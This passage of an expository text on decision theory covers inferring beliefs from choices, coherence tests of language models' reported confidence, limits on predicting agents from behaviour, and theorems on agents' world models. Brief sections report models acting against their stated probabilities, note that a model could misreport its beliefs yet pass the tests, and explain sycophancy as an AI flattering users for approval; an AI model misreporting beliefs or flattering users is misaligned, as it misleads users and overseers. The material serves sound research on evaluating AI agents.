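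0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%

If a judge detains only defendants whose risk is at least 50%, detaining 60% of all defendants would imply an average risk of at least 30%. But the average has to be 20%, so no information can justify detaining that many. The judge can detain at most 40%, which requires information that puts exactly those defendants at a risk of 50% and everyone else at zero. A judge who learns nothing about individual defendants thinks each has a risk of 20% and releases them all.

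The analyst can also use the detention rate to put bounds on an unknown prior or on the judge's values. A detention rate of 60% is consistent with any prior between 30% and 80%. The prior is 80% if all the detained defendants are sure to reoffend and all the released ones have a 50% risk. If instead the prior is known to be 20% but the judge's values are uncertain, the threshold for detention can be at most 1/3, because 0.6 × 1/3 = 20%. The judge would then consider releasing someone who reoffends at least twice as bad as detaining someone who would not have reoffended.

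With more states, observed choices restrict the prior in more ways. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing which of three states is true and 0 otherwise, and it guesses each state a third of the time. Doval and colleagues show that its prior probability for each state must then be at least 1/9, and that no two of these probabilities can differ by more than 1/2. An agent with a prior of 80%, 10% and 10% could not guess each state equally often, whatever it learned.

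Observing two decisions based on the same information can rule out still more. Suppose an investor can buy either, both or neither of two assets that do well in the same state, and the second always pays more than the first. An investor who buys the first and refuses the second can't be using the same information for both decisions, even though how often they buy each asset, taken separately, might look rational.

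All of this requires the observer to know the utility function, or at least to restrict it. Zambrano proved that when the observer knows neither the utilities nor the beliefs, any sequence of actions can maximize expected utility, so nothing is testable.

### One belief for many valuations

A choice between two options shows only that the chosen one was at least as good as the other, so it gives the observer an inequality, while a valuation gives an equation. In *What were you thinking?*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2022) imagine a fund manager who must state a *certainty equivalent* for each uncertain option, meaning a sure amount that the manager considers exactly as good. They ask when a single belief can justify all of these valuations.

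If option a pays xₐ(s) in state s, measured in utility, and the manager values it at cₐ, the belief must satisfy

Σₛ p(s) · xₐ(s) = cₐ

for every option at once. With n states, n − 1 independent valuations are enough to fix the belief completely, and every further valuation is a test of it.

In their example, two states represent different long-run effects of global warming. The first option pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, the second option pays the reverse, and the third pays 0.4 in both. The manager values all three at 0.4. Valuing the first option at 0.4 requires a 40% probability for the first state, and valuing the second at 0.4 requires 40% for the second state, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. The same problem can be shown without probabilities. Half of the first option plus half of the second pays 0.5 for certain, but the manager's valuations put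 the combination at only 0.4.

More generally, some belief justifies all the valuations unless a portfolio of options, with negative amounts allowed, pays less in every state than the manager's valuations imply. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of finance, which connects prices that allow no riskless profit with the existence of probabilities that explain them. Gilboa and Samuelson interpret it instead as a test of whether a set of decisions is coherent.

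Checking the valuations in pairs is enough when there are two states, but not when there are three. Suppose a manager values three bets, each paying 1 in a different state, at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Any two of these values are consistent, because the remaining probability can be assigned to the third state. But all three add up to 1.2 rather than 1, so no belief justifies them.

The manager might reply that nobody knows the probability of either climate outcome. Gilboa and Samuelson's own theorem covers this defense by allowing the manager to hold a set of probabilities and value each option by its lowest expected utility across the set (the maxmin rule). If the set contains every probability between 40% and 60%, that value is 0.4 for each option in the climate example. The skeptic's portfolios may now contain at most one negative amount, but the portfolio used against the manager has two when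 written out in full. That portfolio is therefore not allowed, and the manager can defend valuations that no single belief would justify.

### Tests on language models

Researchers can tell a language model its payoffs and ask it for a probability. They can then check whether the belief it reports justifies its choices. This is a stricter test than any of those above, which require only that some belief would justify them.

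*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models could answer a question or abstain, and the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer. If, for example, a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −9, answering is worthwhile only with a confidence of at least 90%. In the experiment, raising the penalty barely changed how often models abstained. Their reported confidence was informative, and abstaining whenever it was too low would have avoided large losses.

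If we ignore what the models reported, their behavior is still easy to rationalize. A model that answers everything might be almost certain of every answer, or it might doubt that anyone will apply the penalty.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, kept the evidence fixed and changed only the stakes. They took 200 cases from 20 public datasets, such as whether a particular student would drop out of a course. They first asked each model for a probability with no mention of a decision, and averaged five replies. In a fresh conversation, they then gave the model the same evidence with a pair of costs, and asked for a probability and an action. If acting needlessly costs F and failing to act when needed costs M, acting is best when the probability is at least

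F / (F + M)

For example, if unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the model should offer support whenever the chance of dropping out is at least 9.1%. Five pairs of costs gave thresholds from 9.1% to 90.9%. With eight ways of describing each decision, including insurance and betting, and two repetitions, this came to 16,000 prompts per model for each prompting style.

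Even without the reported probabilities, this design could expose incoherence. Five thresholds and two actions allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of choice in each case. A fixed belief can explain only six of them, since the model must act at every threshold below its belief and hold back at every threshold above it. But if the belief may change with the threshold, it can explain all 32.

The six models, which had between 2 and 12 billion parameters, acted against the probabilities they had just reported and reported different probabilities when only the costs had changed. Training each model on its own original probabilities and the actions these implied made its decisions substantially more coherent. In many situations, the improvement carried over to subjects and descriptions that were not in the training data.

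Larger models do better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number per case could predict a model's responses to many different prompts. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They gave the model 16 prompts per case. Some asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and others specified a threshold, the costs of errors or the terms of a bet. They inferred a degree of belief from some of the responses and used it to predict the others.

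If the link between belief and response could take any form, a single number could encode any behavior, so such a model's success would mean nothing. Smolin and Wilder therefore required that a higher belief always push a given decision in the same direction. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time. They stayed accurate for kinds of prompt and subject areas that the researchers had not used to fit the link. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

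A reported probability might also reflect something other than a belief about the world. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's confidence in an answer was more closely related to whether the model later stood by the answer or abstained than to whether the answer was right.

A payoff stated in a prompt may also differ from the model's objective. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, consider it a strong assumption that the two match, because it is hard to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. They devised two tests that work with any utility function depending only on the action and the true state. The tests can do this because they use the reported probability in place of the unknown belief.

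The first test is whether the reported probability contains all the model's information about the state. If it does, the model's decision shouldn't help us predict the state any better once we know the probability. The second test is whether, under at least one way of valuing the actions, a higher probability of illness moves the model towards actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill. The researchers proved that an approximately rational agent with the reported beliefs could behave as the model does if and only if both conditions hold.

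They applied the tests to four medical diagnosis tasks, with 200 patients in each and five repetitions. The models were GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model estimated the probability of the condition in one conversation and, in another, diagnosed it, ruled it out or deferred. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, so the models' decisions contained information that their reported probabilities left out. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others, though some of these smaller averages were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

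The results were better on the second test. In nine combinations, decisions clearly moved in the right direction as the reported probability rose. Six others were consistent with a weaker version of the condition, and only Llama on the fever task violated it.

A model that passed both tests could still be misreporting its beliefs. If it consistently reported half of its real probability of illness, for example, its decisions would still vary with the reported number, and that number would contain all of the model's information. An observer who didn't know its utilities would conclude that they heavily penalized missed illnesses.

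## How far experience narrows an agent's beliefs and its behaviour

So far, the beliefs that rationalize an agent's behavior have rarely had to fit what the agent has seen. But an agent that has trained in one environment for long enough should at least know what its actions do there. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well an observer who knows such an agent's utility function can predict its decisions in a new environment. The observer can rule out some decisions, but only under demanding conditions.

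### Correct beliefs about the training environment

Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs as a *causal world model*. It lists the variables that matter, such as a patient's treatment, blood pressure and recovery, and gives a formula for computing each one from other variables and hidden factors. An *intervention* fixes a variable from outside, which replaces its formula with a constant. The other formulas stay the same, so the model also makes predictions for situations the agent has never met.

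An agent is *grounded* in an environment if, for every decision it could make there, its model gives the recorded variables their true probabilities. A grounded agent may still be wrong about the effects of interventions on variables other than its decision, because different formulas can produce the same probabilities.

Suppose a medical AI chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to recover. There are five equally common types of patient:

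| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | No | Yes |
| 2 | Poor | No | Yes |
| 3 | Poor | Yes | No |
| 4 | Good | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Poor | No | No |

Treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 cures 60%, so the AI learns to prescribe treatment 1. It then moves to a clinic where every patient also takes a drug that guarantees good blood pressure. The drug changes nothing for patients of types 1 and 4. The AI's training data includes no patients of the other three types with good blood pressure, so the AI can't learn from that data how they will respond.

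In one model that fits the training data perfectly, none of these three types now recovers with treatment 0, and types 3 and 5 recover with treatment 1, so treatment 1 is better, by 80% to 20%. In another model that fits equally well, all three types recover with treatment 0 and none with treatment 1, so treatment 0 is better, by 80% to 40%. The AI would behave the same way in training with either model.

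### When an observer can rule out a decision

Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of the patients, and both recover with treatment 1. The AI must therefore expect treatment 1 to cure between 40% and 100% of patients at the new clinic, depending on what it believes about the other 60%. For treatment 0, the range is 20% to 80%.

Bellot and colleagues define the *preference gap* as the difference between the expected utilities of two decisions. The gap is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 in the worst case for treatment 1 and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 in the worst case for treatment 0. Since both numbers are negative, the AI may choose either treatment. Without any training data both would be −1, so experience has narrowed the AI's beliefs, but not enough to rule out either treatment.

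Their first theorem generalizes this calculation. Let utility lie between 0 and 1, and let z be the condition that the new environment imposes. P_d(z) is how often z occurred in training under decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. If the agent has no information about the individual case, an observer can rule out decision d* if and only if, for some other decision d,

P_d(z) · E_d[Y | z] > P_d*(z) · E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z)

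The left side is the lowest expected utility d could have in the new environment, given the training data, and the right side is the highest d* could have. The comparison is the same as for the levers, except that experience has narrowed the ranges.

If z is equally common under both decisions, the inequality reduces to

P(z) > 1 / (1 + E_d[Y | z] − E_d*[Y | z])

Among training patients with good blood pressure, treatment 1 cured everyone and treatment 0 cured half. With these success rates, an observer could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two-thirds of training patients had good blood pressure, but only 40% did. Even if treatment 1 had cured all the patients among them who received it and treatment 0 had cured none, more than half of training patients would have needed good blood pressure.

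Predicting what the AI will do for a particular kind of patient can be harder still. Suppose 90% of training patients had good blood pressure, but only 10% of all patients had both good blood pressure and a certain symptom. Whatever the success rates, an observer can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment for patients with the symptom. The AI might believe that the drug will cause the symptom in everyone whose blood pressure used to be poor. They would make up half of the patients with the symptom, and the AI has no experience of how they respond.

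### Weaker assumptions about the agent

Real agents may not be perfectly grounded, and an observer may not know exactly what they value or what has changed. The table shows how this affects the worst cases in the medical example:

| What the observer assumes | Worst case for treatment 1 | Worst case for treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding and known utility | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Approximate grounding | −0.55 | −0.88 |
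| Utility is a proxy that agrees with recovery in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the AI's probability for any event in training can be off by up to 10 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues estimated these two numbers by sampling random distributions, a method that can miss the worst distribution. The exact minima are −0.6 and −0.9.

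In the third row, the AI has its own notion of health, which may differ from the recovery that doctors measure. Whenever a patient recovers, the AI counts the patient as healthy with a probability α of at least 0.9. The best case for treatment 0 rises from 0.8 to 1, because the AI might also count unrecovered patients as healthy. The worst case for treatment 1 is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. Even with α = 1, it would be −0.6 rather than −0.4. Part of this uncertainty is about the AI's values, which the observer no longer fully knows.

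The last row follows from a general theorem. If the agent learns that the process behind some variable has changed, but not how, no training data can rule out any decision. Some information about the change helps. For example, if the agent knows that 90% of the new patients have good blood pressure, the worst cases for those patients are no lower than about −0.56 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0.

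The agent may also ignore differences in expected utility smaller than some threshold λ. The worst-case gap must then exceed λ before an observer can rule anything out.

### More training environments and causal knowledge

Training in several environments makes an agent at least as predictable as training in one, because the observer can use whichever environment gives the tightest limit for each decision. Suppose the new clinic fixes both blood pressure and diet, and the AI has also trained at a clinic that fixed blood pressure alone. At that earlier clinic, 75% of patients had the right diet, and among them treatment 1 cured everyone and treatment 0 cured half. The AI must then expect treatment 1 to cure at least 75% of patients at the new clinic, and treatment 0 to cure at most 62.5% (half of the 75%, plus all of the remaining 25%). The observer can therefore rule out the AI choosing treatment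 0. Data from ordinary training alone would not have been enough, because only 30% of patients there had both good blood pressure and the right diet.

Knowledge of causes can have the same effect without further training. The medical AI was hard to predict because some hidden factor might influence both blood pressure and recovery. Suppose the AI and the observer both know that the only such factor is how active patients are, and that the data include this. Then, among patients with good blood pressure, the drug doesn't change the success rates for active patients or for inactive ones. Treatment 1 cured all of these patients. If treatment 0 cured 70% of the active ones and 30% of the inactive ones, the AI can't expect it to cure more than 70% at the new clinic, whatever the mix of patients. Even in the worst case for treatment 1, its expected success rate is now 0.3 higher than treatment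 0's.

All these results assume unlimited data and a model without feedback loops. They also assume that the AI takes each possible decision at least some of the time in training. Bellot and colleagues think this may be reasonable if the AI explores before settling on a policy, but many agents have no good reason to explore that much.

### Actions the agent never tries

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, a simple *bandit problem*. Machine A pays 0.5 every time, and the agent knows this. Machine B pays either 0.8 every time or 0.2 every time, and the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that it pays 0.8. B's expected payoff is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, so an agent that cares only about the next payment plays A. It receives 0.5, as expected, and learns nothing about B, so it keeps playing A. If B in fact pays 0.8, the agent earns 0.3 less per round than it could,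 but nothing it sees contradicts its beliefs.

A patient agent might try B, since one attempt would settle the question. Trying B lowers the expected reward in the current round by 0.12 but brings a 30% chance of gaining 0.3 in each later round. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, trying B is worthwhile when δ is above about 0.57. But an agent that gives B only a 1% chance of yielding 0.8 needs a δ above about 0.99. For any δ below 1, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never tries B, and it doesn't have to expect permanent punishment for doing so, as an agent with the dogmatic prior does.

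The agent is in a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is best given that player's beliefs, and the feedback the player receives never contradicts those beliefs. Players can still be wrong about what would have happened if they had acted differently. Battigalli (1987) and Fudenberg and Levine (1993) introduced the idea independently, according to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026).

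Experience limits which levers a single agent can justify pulling forever, even if the agent can hold any belief about the levers it never tries. The agent can justify pulling a lever once if that lever might turn out well, but it can justify pulling it forever only if the lever's actual average payoff is at least as good as the worst possible payoff of every alternative. For example, suppose an agent knows that lever A pays at least 0.2 and knows nothing about lever B. Some belief can justify pulling B once, whatever it pays, but the agent can settle on B only if B pays at least 0.2 on average.

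*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) illustrates the difference between mistakes that experience corrects and mistakes it doesn't. An imaginary tribe performs a ritual before every dawn, believing the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe values a morning with the ritual at 9 and expects a morning without it to be worth 0. The sun rises every day, as expected, and the tribe never finds out that it would have risen anyway.

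In the other example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people start breeding cobras to collect the money, and some of the snakes escape. The utility turns out to be −5, so the governor changes his mind and withdraws the bounty. Unlike the governor, the tribe never takes the action that its false belief is about.

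Better feedback reduces the number of behaviors that can persist in this way. If the gambler could watch someone else play machine B, the false belief would not survive. Formenti proves a general version for players who suspect that all their models are wrong. More informative feedback can remove equilibrium behaviors but never add any. But greater aversion to uncertainty doesn't always enlarge the set of equilibrium behaviors, unlike in the earlier result for single decisions, where ambiguity aversion never made a justifiable action unjustifiable.

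### When all the agent's theories are wrong

In a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent's beliefs correctly predict what it sees. An agent whose theories are all wrong may have no such beliefs. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo (2016) proposed *Berk-Nash equilibrium* for this case. In this equilibrium, the agent takes the action that is best given its beliefs, and it believes whichever of its theories comes closest to the data that the action produces.

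*Epistemic Traps* (2026) uses this idea to explain sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an agent wants approval, and users approve of honest answers 80% of the time and flattering ones 60% of the time. An agent with a correct model always chooses honesty. But an agent might consider only two theories, that users approve of 80% of flattering answers and 20% of honest ones, or the reverse. If it starts out flattering users, it sees 60% approval, which is closer to 80% than to 20%, so it adopts the first theory and goes on flattering. If it starts out honest, it sees 80% approval, adopts the second theory and stays honest. Both behaviors are stable, though the agent wants approval in both cases.

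With enough data, the flattering agent could notice that 60% fits neither theory, but it has no third theory to adopt. The trap disappears if users approve of flattery less than half the time and of honesty more than half the time. *Epistemic Traps* finds that honesty is then the only stable choice, even for an agent with a wrong model.

A wrong theory can also keep an agent from ever settling on one action. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, an agent thinks that one of two actions succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact both succeed 50% of the time. While the agent takes the first action, each pair of one success and one failure multiplies the odds that the second action is better by 4/3. Eventually the agent switches, and the same kind of evidence accumulates against the second action. The agent keeps switching forever because its beliefs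 never settle in favor of either action.

Halpern and colleagues prove that if the environment involves no chance and the agent's initial set of models includes the true one, the agent always reaches a steady state. In that state the agent can still, like the tribe, hold a false belief about an action it hasn't tried.

### What competence requires an agent to know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a large enough set of interventions on that environment.

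The umbrella carrier shows how the proof works. This person switches from taking nothing to taking the sound umbrella when the chance of rain passes 25%. Suppose we announce that a machine will make it rain with probability m and otherwise leave the weather alone, and we find that the person switches when m passes 1/6. If r is the natural chance of rain, then

1/6 + (5/6) · r = 1/4

so r is 10%. If the person merely maximizes expected utility, 10% is what they believe. If their choices are in fact the best ones, 10% is the true chance of rain. With more variables, Richens and Everitt combine many interventions and use the points at which the agent switches to work out how all the variables relevant to its utility influence one another.

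The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must do well under every mixture of *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as fixing its value.
- Its decisions must not affect the environment's influence on its utility, as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain.
- The best policy must depend on the environment.
- The observer must know the utility function.

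Even then, the theorem covers only "almost all" environments, because in some finely balanced ones a variable can change without affecting expected utility. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up on this case, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

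The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its *regret* is how much less expected utility it gets than the best policy would. If the regret is always at most δ, the error in the recovered probabilities grows from zero in proportion to δ while δ is small. With a regret of at most 0.1, the umbrella carrier may switch up to 1.25 percentage points too early or too late, which makes the estimate of r wrong by up to 1.5 points. Weak causal links may also go undetected when the agent is imperfect.

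### Competence at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goal instead of its environment. The agent can be told to pursue any sequence of up to n subgoals, or any choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other.

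To find out how likely the agent thinks an action is to have a certain result, we can give it an either-or goal. It must take the action 100 times, after first betting on whether the result will occur at most k times or more than k times. If it switches bets when k reaches about 30, the probability must be about 30%. In general, if the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

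If an agent can handle 201 subgoals with δ = 10%, the error for an event with a probability of 50% is at most about 5 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1%, the limit is about 1 point, which is about as large as the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. An agent this competent can therefore still have badly wrong beliefs about rare accidents.

Agents with only one-step goals need no such model. To choose the better of two buttons, an agent needs to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely each is to work. It acts the same way whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for all one-step goals puts no limits on the probabilities.

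They also tested the idea in simulated environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. Even so, the average error in the recovered model was low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

If we assume only that the agent does well according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. So an observer who places no restrictions on the agent's beliefs can still learn what it believes its actions do by watching it pursue enough known goals.

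These theorems are consistent with the medical example, because the AI there had shown its competence only in training. If it also did well at clinics that fix blood pressure, its model of those clinics would have to be right. But the theorems don't guarantee that training will make an agent competent. The gambler who never tries machine B doesn't meet their conditions, and neither does an agent with a dogmatic prior.

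The goals theorem also doesn't cover the kind of knowledge the medical AI lacked. Suppose an agent's environment includes patients' stress and blood pressure, which rise and fall together. The agent may achieve every goal without knowing which causes the other, because none of its actions changes one without the other. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to interventions on the environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

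### Average competence and partial observation

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens the requirement from low regret on every goal to low average regret, and allows agents that choose at random. In one version of the bound, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

1.73/√n + 1.5 × (average regret)

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Here n is the number of attempts in each either-or goal, and regret is the fractional loss in the chance of success. With 400 attempts and an average regret of 2%, the first two terms add up to about 12 percentage points. Longer goals reduce the first term but not the second.

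Nayebi also covers agents that observe only part of the environment. If two histories call for opposite confident bets, such an agent must remember enough to tell them apart, because treating them alike would make it lose in at least one case. But its bets may not determine its probabilities. At even odds, an agent bets on an event whether it considers it 60% or 90% likely. Nayebi proves that two environments can have the same best bet on every possible test but different probabilities.

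Varying the odds solves this problem, as varying the stakes did for language models. If the agent must choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, the chance at which it switches reveals the probability it assigns to the event. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points. An agent's competence at some tasks reveals only the knowledge those tasks require.

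Nayebi shows that even perfect knowledge of what each action does doesn't generally determine what would have happened to the same individual under a different action. In the medical example, each treatment cures a third of the patients with poor blood pressure, but the training data don't show whether these are the same patients. Treatment 0 actually cures type 3 and treatment 1 cures type 2, but a grounded AI could believe that both treatments cure the same patients.

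An AI that only counts recoveries is indifferent between the treatments for these patients, whether it believes the treatments cure the same people or different people. But suppose its utility function also penalizes harm, which Bellot and colleagues define as leaving someone worse off than a default treatment would have. If treatment 0 is the default, the AI will prescribe it if it believes the two treatments cure different people, and will remain indifferent if it believes they cure the same people.
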